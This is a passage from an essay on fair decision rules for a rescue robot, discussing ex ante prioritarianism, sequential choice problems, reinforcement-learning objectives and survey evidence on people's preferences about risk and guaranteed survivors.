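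A new casualty makes the decision harder. Suppose Ann has won the toss against Ben when the robot finds a third person, Cem, with an equal claim. In the parallel kidney case, Stefánsson would hold a weighted lottery that gives the newcomer a one in three chance and the first winner two in three. Ann's chance from the start is then 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three, and so is Ben's, since he might have won the first toss. A fresh draw among all three would also give each of them one in three from the start, but it would let Ben compete again after losing the toss. The case for the weighted lottery therefore has to rest on the finality of the first draw.

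The same method can handle new information about a rescue. Suppose the robot learns after Ann wins the draw that digging her out would work only half the time, while digging Ben out is still certain to work. If the robot had known this before the draw, the best draw under the square-root rule would have picked Ann one time in three. It can still give her that overall chance by letting her win stand with probability 2/3 and otherwise digging out Ben.

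### Gustafsson's two branches

Whether to commit to a plan can depend on when the plan is judged, because a plan that looks best at the start often includes choices that look wrong when the time comes to make them. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) uses this conflict to argue that ex ante prioritarianism can leave everyone with worse prospects.

His decision tree starts with a chance event that leads to one of two equally likely branches, each ending in a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives Alice and Bob a well-being of 1 each. Going down gives one of them 1 + δ + ε and the other 1 − δ, with Alice gaining in one branch and Bob in the other. For any concave transform, there are positive values of δ and ε for which the loss of δ counts for more than the gain of δ + ε, so the rule favors going up in both branches. At the start,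 though, a plan of always going down gives each person an expected well-being of 1 + ε/2, compared with 1 for always going up. With square roots, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, going up scores 2 and going down scores 1.97 in each branch, but always going down gives each person an expected well-being of 1.05.

Neither choice violates the ordinary unanimity condition, because in each branch somebody does worse by going down. Gustafsson therefore states a sequential version, under which a plan is unacceptable if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation.

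The problem also arises when only life and death are at stake. Suppose the robot can always toss a coin for Ann and Ben, or it can use two air lines, one that works 80 per cent of the time and one that works 25 per cent. The rubble determines which of them can get the better line, and before the robot arrives, Ann and Ben are equally likely to be the one who can. On arrival, the lines score 1.394 and the coin scores 1.414, so the robot tosses the coin.

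| Plan made before arrival | Ann's chance | Ben's chance | Square-root score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always toss the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
| Use the lines only if Ann gets the better one | 0.65 | 0.375 | 1.419 |
| Use the lines only if Ben gets the better one | 0.375 | 0.65 | 1.419 |
| Always use the lines | 0.525 | 0.525 | 1.449 |

Judged at the start, the plan that the rule follows is the worst of the four. Each person's chance of survival is 2.5 percentage points lower here than it could have been. If the rule uses square roots and the alternative is a coin toss, this loss can't exceed about 8.6 points, but it can be larger if the rule gives stronger priority to the person with the lower chance. Under leximin, the AI would reject lines that work 100 and 49 per cent of the time, although always using them would give each person a 74.5 per cent chance.

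A rule that counts expected survivors never has this problem, since the expected number at the start is the average of the expected numbers in the branches. A concave transform of each person's outcome also avoids the problem in the rescue, where it amounts to counting survivors, but not in the original tree. That tree's final choices involve no risk, so Gustafsson's argument covers every form of prioritarianism that judges each choice as if it were the whole problem.

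Fleurbaey's criterion answers a related objection to prioritarianism but doesn't solve the sequential problem. Toby Ord showed that outcome-based prioritarianism can make everyone's expectation worse and also increase inequality. Suppose a gamble gives two people either 4 each or 100 each, with equal probability, and the alternative gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. The square-root rule scores the gamble at 12 and the alternative at 13, so it picks the unequal result, although the gamble gives both people an expected 52. Fleurbaey's criterion avoids this by valuing the gamble at 52 and the alternative at 42.25. But in Gustafsson's tree it values going up at 1 and going down at 0.97, so it also goes up in both branches.

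### Judging from the start

A prioritarian might say that always going down isn't really feasible, because someone following the rule will choose differently later. Gustafsson replies that this is a fact about the rule being assessed, so the prioritarian can't use it to defend the rule. The reply is even stronger for a machine, since its designers can write the later choices into the program.

The rule could also be *resolute*, picking the plan that is best as judged from one privileged moment and sticking to it. Gustafsson asks which moment that should be. The first moment in a decision tree depends only on where someone began drawing the tree. An agent's own first choice doesn't work either, because different agents may face the choices in the two branches. Two robots each switched on after the collapse would both toss the coin, and together they would still carry out the plan that is worse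 for everybody. Going back to the beginning of time avoids this problem, but many people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had an expected well-being then.

He also objects that a resolute rule no longer gives priority to the badly off. Suppose the robot arrives and finds that Ben can get only the poor line. A resolute robot uses the lines and leaves him with a 25 per cent chance, although a coin would give him 50 per cent. The only justification is that Ben would have had the better line in a branch that didn't happen. Gustafsson thinks such expectations matter at the start, when everyone still faces both branches, but have no weight once the branch is known.

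A city council could reasonably judge chances as of the day it adopts the rule, so the arbitrariness of choosing a moment seems less serious for a machine than for a moral theory. But judging early enough to remove the sequential problem also removes most of the reason for using a chance-based rule. If nobody knows who will be under which slab, Ann and Ben have equal chances under any plan that doesn't mention them by name. When everyone's chance is the same, the plan with the highest square-root score is the one with the most expected survivors. The coin toss also becomes unnecessary, because always digging out the person nearest the door gives each of them a 50 per cent chance.

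Stefánsson instead defends judging chances after the first event. In his example, an event with even odds decides whether Ann or Ben gets the higher chance. The first option gives one of them a 0.39 chance and the other 0.60, while the second gives them 0.30 and 0.70. Before the event, each person has a 0.495 chance under the first option and 0.5 under the second. Stefánsson's view still favours the first, because the square roots of the two chances after the event add up to about 1.40, compared with 1.38 for the second. He counts this as an advantage, since the first option would be better however the event turned out. Gustafsson's sequential condition rules out that choice.

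Stefánsson's view also applies when only Ann is involved. If her chance of survival is equally likely to turn out to be 0.39 or 0.60 under one option, and 0.30 or 0.70 under another, it favours the first, which lowers her overall chance from 0.50 to 0.495. He replies that a rise from 0.30 to 0.39 may be worth more to her than one from 0.60 to 0.70. That is hard to accept if Ann only wants to live, because she then has no reason to care at which stage her luck is decided.

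After the coin toss, the chances are 1 and 0 whoever wins, so a rule applied at that point gives Coin the same score as Named. To keep the preference for Coin, the robot must treat the toss as part of the chance it is distributing, but treat the position of the rubble as an event that comes before that distribution. Stefánsson's account of claims suggests a reason for this distinction, but software would need an explicit rule for classifying random events.

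### Programs that learn over several steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions with a high total reward, or *return*. If the actions affect several people, each person can have a separate return, and the designers must decide how to combine them. They can apply a concave transform to each person's expected return and add up the results, which gives a chance-based objective called *scalarised expected returns*. They can instead apply the transform to the returns at the end of each run and average over runs. This outcome-based objective is called *expected scalarised returns*.

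Suppose Ann and Ben are waiting for heavy lifting equipment and need water. A first delivery brings 4 litres to one of them, chosen at random. The robot can then bring 4 more litres to either. The table uses square roots.

| What the robot does with the second delivery | Expected litres for Ann and Ben | Transform of expected litres | Expected transform of litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives it to Ann | 6 and 2 | 3.86 | 3.41 |
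| Tosses a coin | 4 and 4 | 4 | 3.41 |
| Gives it to whoever has none | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

The chance-based objective ranks the coin equal to the last policy, although half the time the coin leaves one person with 8 litres and the other with nothing. The outcome-based objective ranks the coin equal to always choosing Ann.

Ordinary step-by-step optimisation can't find the best policy for the outcome-based objective. It works backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the best future reward in each state. This works when the objective is a plain sum, because the water already delivered adds the same amount to the score whichever action comes next. With square roots, the gain from a delivery depends on how much the recipient already has. Another 4 litres adds 2 to the score if the recipient has none, but only 0.83 if the recipient already has 4. A program whose state records only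 that one delivery remains can't distinguish these cases, so it can't determine whom to help.

Designers can fix this by adding each person's running total to the state. The program then treats "Ann has 4, Ben has 0" and "Ann has 0, Ben has 4" as different states and can learn the right action in each. The designers set every reward to zero until the end, when the reward is the sum of the square roots of the final totals. The usual methods then work again, because the objective is a plain expected reward. Researchers call the running total a *stock* and the method *stock augmentation*.

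Tracking each person's total requires a much larger number of states. If ten people could each have received any whole number of litres from 0 to 10, there are about 26 billion combinations of totals. Designers can group similar totals, but doing so loses some of the distinctions that the objective depends on.

Running totals don't fix the chance-based objective, because Ben's expected return also depends on what the robot would have done in branches that never occurred, and a record of actual deliveries doesn't include that. For a small problem, designers can solve for the whole policy at once by treating the frequency of each action in each state as the unknown. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies, so standard methods can maximize a sum of concave functions of those returns. But the resulting plan is made at the start, and a robot that recalculates halfway through may abandon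 it, as it did with the coin. The Munich trajectory planner replans at every time step, so a planner of that kind would need a stored commitment to its original plan before it could follow this sort of chance-based objective.

A robot whose rule puts extra value on the first survivor also has to remember earlier rescues. Suppose it has already rescued one person today and finds two more in another building. Under the bonus of nine lives, the earlier rescue has the same effect as the firefighter standing safely outside, so a robot that remembers it is more willing to use a jack than one that has forgotten it. Remembering makes the choice consistent, but the risk these two people face then depends on whether the robot rescued someone else earlier that day.

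### When the robot can't tell who is who

Mahtani's problem for the unanimity condition also affects the square-root rule. Suppose dust covers the two casualties, so the robot can't tell whether Ann is on the left or the right. Digging on the left scores 1 if the robot labels people by position and 1.414 if it labels them by name. So digging on the left is clearly worse than a coin toss when the robot uses positions, but ties with it when the robot uses names.

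The problem comes from the logician Gottlob Frege's puzzle about names. Somebody can believe that Hesperus is overhead without believing that Phosphorus is, even though both are names for Venus. They can also assign different probabilities to the two claims.

In *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of medicine. She knows that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones is late, but not which of them is Alice. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. If the doctor gives the full dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda can each expect 5, which is more than the 4 they would get from splitting it. But the same choice is certain to give Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0. The option favoured by the square-root rule therefore depends on which names the doctor uses. With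 first names, the rule favours treating the first arrival, which scores 4.47, over splitting the dose, which scores 4. With surnames, it favours splitting, because treating the first arrival scores only 3.16.

It would be convenient to rule out the awkward labels. The paper considers several ways to do so and rejects them all:

- Allowing only proper names doesn't help, because the doctor can decide to call the first arrival Frank.
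- Using the labels she knows most about would let an irrelevant new fact about a patient change the verdict.
- Requiring labels that pick out the same person in every possibility fails because she is unsure whether Alice is Ms Smith, so the two names can't both pass.

Choosing one set of labels as correct would itself be a moral decision, but the rule was supposed to depend only on each person's prospects.

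The puzzle also makes it easy to hide inequality. In the paper's example, six people have expected well-being of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die out of sight. The doctor can define six new labels by the result, so that one label refers to the first person if the die shows 1, to the second if it shows 2, and so on. Every new label then has an expectation of 2. Relabelling raises the square-root score from 7.86 to 8.49 without changing what anybody gets. The total is 12 either way, so relabelling doesn't affect a rule that counts expected survivors. It also doesn't affect outcome-based rules that treat people alike, because they depend only on the pattern of results in each possible outcome, not on who gets which result.

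Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk reply to Mahtani in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025) by defending a solution that resembles the standard answer to a similar puzzle in the logic of knowledge. They also argue that the damage to ethics and welfare economics would be limited even without a solution. That may be right about the unanimity condition, which applies only when everyone does better. The square-root rule depends much more on how people are labelled, because its score can change whenever people's chances are unequal and the robot is unsure who is who.

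### Which probabilities should count

A robot's survival estimates are probabilities based on the information it has, so they change when it learns something. Stefánsson thinks these are the wrong probabilities for judging fairness, because a higher estimate isn't in itself good for the person. Suppose new evidence shows that a woman called Daphne is more likely to survive than her doctors believed. She would welcome the news, but it wouldn't improve her situation, which was already better than they thought.

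Using objective chances instead, as Stefánsson does, would remove much of the problem with labels. If Ann is on the left and the robot digs there, her objective chance is 1, whatever the robot calls her. The robot doesn't know whether the chances are 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben or the other way round, but both possibilities score 1, so it can work out that a coin toss would be fairer without finding out who is who. Because objective chances don't depend on what anyone knows, a coin that someone has already tossed and covered would not equalise them, even if nobody had seen the result.

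Using the robot's own estimates would also give it a reason to avoid information, which would be a bad design for a rescue robot. Suppose it can't randomise and is about to dig on the left. If it doesn't know who is there, the score is 1.414, but a quick scan of the person's face would lower it to 1. The robot would skip the scan even if that cut the rescue's success rate to 60 per cent, just as it would accept that loss to hold a slow draw.

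Stefánsson tests his own view on two vaccines that each prevent a fatal disease but kill one child. Doctors know that the first will kill a child with a rare mutation, while the second could kill any child. He thinks it is worth paying something to use the second. If an oracle offered to reveal the second vaccine's victim, someone who cares about estimated chances would pay not to hear. On Stefánsson's view, there may be good reason to listen, because the children's objective chances would still have been equal and adults could try to make the rest of that child's life as good as possible.

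But his view also implies that the second vaccine is worth the extra cost even if the oracle names the victim before anyone chooses. He admits this may seem counterintuitive, and suggests that people find it hard to imagine knowing the result of a truly random process. Such knowledge is easier to imagine when a robot gets its random numbers from software, because anyone who knows the starting value can predict the draw. A designer who wants the draw to count as fair therefore has to decide whether that prediction takes Ben's chance away.

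## How far the preference for a guaranteed survivor can be trusted

A robot sometimes lowers both Ann's and Ben's chances of survival to guarantee one survivor, and its designers need a reason for that. Often the main reason is that the choice seems right to many people. Surveys and experiments can show how widely people share this judgement, and whether describing the same options differently changes their minds.

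### One certain death or a hundred small risks

The 1982 technical note *Equity and Public Risk*, by Hammerton and colleagues, tested a choice that Keeney had posed two years earlier. According to Rheinberger and Treich, respondents chose whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person so that the other 99 would live, or let each of the 100 people face a separate 1 per cent risk of death. Of the 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice.

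Both options have one expected death. With separate risks, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance that one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Someone who is averse to catastrophes gives the possible extra deaths more weight than the chance of losing nobody, and so chooses the certain loss of one person.

The note interprets this as catastrophe aversion outweighing equity, because Keeney had proved that a rule based only on the number of deaths can't favour both. But a respondent who cares about fairness needn't follow such a rule. If everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each person has a 1 per cent risk under either option, so fairness between individuals gives no reason to prefer either.

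The majority for the certain death also disappeared when Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the test in *Equity in Social Risk*. Of 53 people, 42 chose the separate risks. Support for the certain death had fallen from 85 per cent to 21 per cent, far too large a drop for small samples to explain, so the answer must depend heavily on the respondents or on details of the presentation.

### Lives saved and lives lost

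The best-known evidence that presentation matters comes from a problem Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. This is a choice between guaranteed survivors and Together at *q* = 1/3.

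When Tversky and Kahneman described the programmes by the number of people saved, 72 per cent of respondents chose the certain rescue. Other respondents read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same, but 78 per cent of this group chose the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich report that dozens of replications have found the same pattern.

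James Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that gave the number of deaths and survivors for every result, so respondents read that 400 people would die and 200 would be saved.

| Wording | Chose the certain rescue, 1981 | Chose the certain rescue, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved only | 72% | 68% |
| Lives saved and deaths | not tested | 43% |
| Deaths only | 22% | 23% |

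If the groups in the 1981 study were alike, at least half of the participants would have changed their choice when the wording changed. At most 22 per cent would have chosen the certain rescue under both descriptions, a small share on which to base a rule that decides who lives.

Druckman's fuller description is probably the best guide to what people choose when they know both facts. Given that description, 43 per cent chose the certain rescue, in line with the guarantee intuition. However, we would expect 50 per cent if everybody were indifferent and picked at random, so we can't tell from this figure how many people held a firm view.

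Even a large majority would have been evidence for only the weak form of the intuition, because both programmes save 200 people on average. The problem also doesn't specify who the 200 are, so some respondents may imagine a fair draw for the treatment, as under Coin, and others a group officials have already chosen, as under Named.

### Later experiments on multiple deaths

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on choices that put several lives at risk. Thirteen point towards accepting catastrophes, which means preferring the wider spread of deaths when the expected number is the same. Three point towards catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that there is more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

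When Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of possible deaths and their probability, at least 70 per cent of respondents chose the gamble each time. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Of these, 67 per cent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse. Paul Slovic and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of several hundred students would rather reduce single-death accidents than accidents that kill 300, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent.

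Apart from the survey by Hammerton and colleagues, the evidence for catastrophe aversion comes from unusual respondents or concerns an especially frightening hazard. Twenty-two senior French officials showed strong aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the constraints of their jobs. A study of nuclear accidents also found aversion. In a study of road accidents, by contrast, Rheinberger estimated that people value a loss of *d* lives at about *d* to the power 0.84, so an accident with ten deaths counts only about seven times as much as one with a single death.

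This is less damaging to the guarantee intuition than it looks. Fischhoff described his options in terms of deaths because he thought that was the natural wording, but the disease problem suggests that this wording pushes people towards gambling. If Tversky and Kahneman's wording is a reason to distrust the 72 per cent who chose the certain rescue, we should also distrust majorities for gambles that researchers described only in terms of deaths.

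Some results are also better evidence about fairness than about catastrophes. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders who might catch a fatal disease. Giving everyone the same dose left each islander with a 10 per cent risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners cut their risk to 5 per cent but left the 50 southerners at 15 per cent. Both options had ten expected deaths, and all but one respondent chose equal doses.

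Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths, whereas the southerners' risk is three times the northerners' if they get no serum. Respondents were much more likely to be thinking about the southerners than about this small increase. When Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

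Most of these studies also describe cases in which many people survive. After an Underground accident with 30 deaths, millions of Londoners are still alive, so a person could be not especially worried about large accidents and still think it matters that either Ann or Ben survives. The disease problem is closer to Ann and Ben's case because everyone in the threatened group may die, though the group is part of a much larger country.

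### An experiment with all four options

In *Managing social risks*, Rohde and Rohde (2015) tested close equivalents of Named, Coin, Together and Separate, using money instead of lives. In each session, each of 11 students in Rotterdam made choices about payments to the other ten. Their choices did not affect their own pay, and at the end the experimenters carried out one decision by one randomly selected student.

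In one version, everyone received either 10 or 5 euros. The equivalent of Named gave the higher payment to the five people whose student numbers had the lowest digit sums, while the equivalent of Coin chose five people at random. For Together, a single draw set the same payment for all ten people, while for Separate each person had an independent draw. The table combines this version with two others that used different payments and probabilities.

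| Choice | More popular option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin or Named | Coin | 68% |
| Together or Coin | Together | 61% |
| Together or Named | Together | 64% |
| Separate or Coin | Separate | 73% |
| Separate or Named | Separate | 77% |
| Separate or Together | Separate | 58% |

The preference for Coin over Named is good evidence of a concern for equal chances, since nothing else differed between them. The preference for Together over Coin is the opposite of the weak guarantee intuition, but it was not universal. Of the 55 students, 21 chose the equivalent of Coin at least twice in three tries, and five chose it every time.

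The popularity of Separate is harder to explain. When *q* and *r* are both 0.5, any rule that averages the values of final outcomes and treats Ann and Ben alike must value Separate exactly halfway between Coin and Together. This is because Separate has a 50 per cent chance of leaving one survivor, which Coin guarantees, and otherwise gives the same even chance of two survivors or none as Together. With ten people, independent draws also rank between the other two options under any rule that consistently penalises or consistently favours a wider spread in the number of survivors.

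Yet the shares of 73 and 58 per cent add up to 131 per cent, so in at least 31 per cent of cases the same student must have preferred independent draws to both alternatives. These students may have been averse to collective risks in the way Linnerooth-Buyer describes. Rohde and Rohde suggest that their results could also reflect a wish to avoid responsibility for how other people fare.

Money is a poor substitute for life in this experiment because even the lowest payment in any version was 4 euros, on top of a participation fee, so no outcome was equivalent to losing everybody. The experiment supports treating equal chances and a guaranteed survivor as separate considerations, but someone could choose as these students did and still want the robot to save one person for certain.

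### Risk preferences for self-driving cars

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany about small risks in ordinary traffic. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it to any of 99 positions. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved, but the car could never hit both road users. Driving exactly in the middle minimised the overall probability of an accident.

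On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. When the self-driving car was empty, each extra passenger in the fuller vehicle increased the distance by about two steps. The results were similar when participants imagined riding in the car themselves, even though leaving the middle made them more likely to die. Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger.

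The participants seem to have understood the trade-off. In a follow-up, 51 people had to place the car where an accident was least likely, and their average position was almost exactly in the middle. But Krügel and Uhl kept only 1,807 of a representative sample of 4,104 people, those who answered both comprehension questions correctly, so the final group may be less representative.

The survey shows that people will accept more accidents to protect a larger number of lives. It doesn't show whether they were counting expected deaths or were especially worried about a large accident, because keeping away from a car with five passengers reduces both the expected deaths and the risk of a large accident. It also doesn't test whether people prefer a guaranteed survivor, since one of the two other road users always escapes a collision.

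Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could be a way to build consensus. That seems reasonable for deciding how much room to leave a cyclist, if people's answers are stable. For rescues like those in the disease problem, whoever wrote the survey could decide, through its wording, whether the robot learned to secure survivors or to gamble.

### Correcting the preference or respecting it

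People may simply be making a mistake when their choice in the disease problem changes with the wording. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same result as letting 400 die, so the wording doesn't change the value of the outcome. On this view, designers should not build the preference for a certain rescue into an AI's decision rule.

But discounting the preference for a guaranteed survivor doesn't give designers a reason to gamble. The framing effect makes the preference for the gamble under the other wording equally doubtful, and a rule that counts expected survivors ranks the two programmes equally.

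Each wording may also draw attention to something people rightly care about. If the robot tosses a coin, somebody is certain to live and somebody else is certain to die. A person who reads about lives saved may think mostly of the certain survivor, while one who reads about deaths may think of the certain victim, as Fleurbaey does when he objects to hazards that are sure to kill someone. Both concerns could be real even if people struggle to keep both in mind.

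This is a plausible defence of the intuition. But if the certain survivor counts in favour of the coin, the certain death may count against it, and a designer can't take the first from one survey and leave out the second. The swing also makes it doubtful that most people have a settled view about how the two compare.

Other findings suggest that the preference is easy to change. Olivola and Sagara showed respondents different patterns of death tolls before giving them the disease problem, and this changed their choices. In Rheinberger's road study, participants held the planner responsible for many small accidents but treated rare large ones as bad luck. Some people may therefore prefer the gamble because they expect less blame if it fails, a reason unrelated to what is best for the people at risk.

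Linnerooth-Buyer defends public attitudes to risk even when they are inconsistent. She points out that we take shoppers' choices seriously even though packaging influences them, that experts have biases too, and that people may care about control or trust as well as the probability of death. These are good reasons not to dismiss public opinion, but a designer can't use them to decide which answer to follow when the same people give two conflicting ones. The comparison with shopping is also limited, because a shopper swayed by packaging is mostly the one harmed, while a badly chosen rescue rule harms people like Ann and Ben.

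Courts have faced a similar question. In 1976 New York City banned large shipments of radioactive material from its roads, and the US Department of Transportation later overrode such bans. By one estimate, the worst credible accident had around a one in a million chance of happening and would lead to about 1,800 later deaths from cancer. A district court sided with the city, partly because the judge thought the department had wrongly dismissed public concern about catastrophes, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The city also doubted that the estimates properly accounted for sabotage and human error, so someone could have supported the ban without giving extra weight to deaths in a large accident.

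### An experiment that would separate the concerns

A better test could start from the four two-person lotteries in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1983), which match Named, Coin, Together and Separate at *q* = *r* = 0.5. Each has one expected death. Respondents would compare the lotteries in pairs and be told clearly who might live and how the robot would choose.

| Comparison | Each person's chance | Probability that nobody survives | What a preference for the first option would suggest |
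|---|---|---|---|
| Coin or Named | differs | 0 under both | concern for equal chances |
| Coin or Together | 0.5 under both | 0 or 0.5 | concern about losing both people, or about spread in the number of deaths |
| Separate or Together | 0.5 under both | 0.25 or 0.5 | the same concerns, or dislike of one event deciding both fates |
| Separate or Coin | 0.5 under both | 0.25 or 0 | dislike of one event deciding both fates, or of a certain death |

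Cases with only two people can't isolate a special concern about having no survivors. This is because, when each person's chance of survival stays fixed, a higher probability of losing both also means a wider spread in the number of deaths and more equal outcomes for the two people.

A case with four people would solve most of this problem. Suppose Plan C has a 75 per cent chance of saving one person and a 25 per cent chance of saving three, while Plan D has a 75 per cent chance of saving two and a 25 per cent chance of saving nobody. A random draw decides who survives. Both plans have the same expected number of survivors (1.5), the same variance in that number, and the same chance of survival for each person (37.5 per cent).

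The two plans also have the same average inequality, although only Plan C guarantees a survivor. Sarin measures inequality in a final result by counting the pairs in which one person does worse than another. There are three such pairs if one or three of the four people survive, four if two survive, and none if everyone dies, so both plans average three.

People might still choose Plan C because they dislike very low numbers of survivors in general. The researchers could check this by adding a fifth person who, like the firefighter outside the building, is safe under both plans. If people prefer Plan C only because it avoids zero survivors, that preference should then disappear. If it stays just as strong, they care about something else.

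The experiment should randomly assign people to descriptions that mention only survivors, only deaths, or both. If most people prefer Coin to Together only when they read about survivors alone, that would support treating the preference as a framing effect. If most people also prefer Coin when they read about deaths alone and when they read both numbers, that would be much better evidence that they value the guarantee itself.

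Researchers should also use separate questions to ask respondents which option is fairer and which they would choose. Bian and Keller (1999), in *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair*, found that Chinese and American respondents judged fairness similarly, but only the Americans' choices matched those judgements. If Bian and Keller had asked only for choices, they could have mistaken this difference for a disagreement about fairness.

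Finally, the researchers could raise *q* in steps from 0.5 to 0.95 and record where each person switches from Coin to Together. A designer would need these switching points, since a bare majority for Coin at *q* = 0.5 is no evidence that people would still choose it at *q* = 0.9. The study would also have to be much bigger than the one in Rotterdam. It would need about 780 people for each description to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a true share of 55 per cent from an even split.
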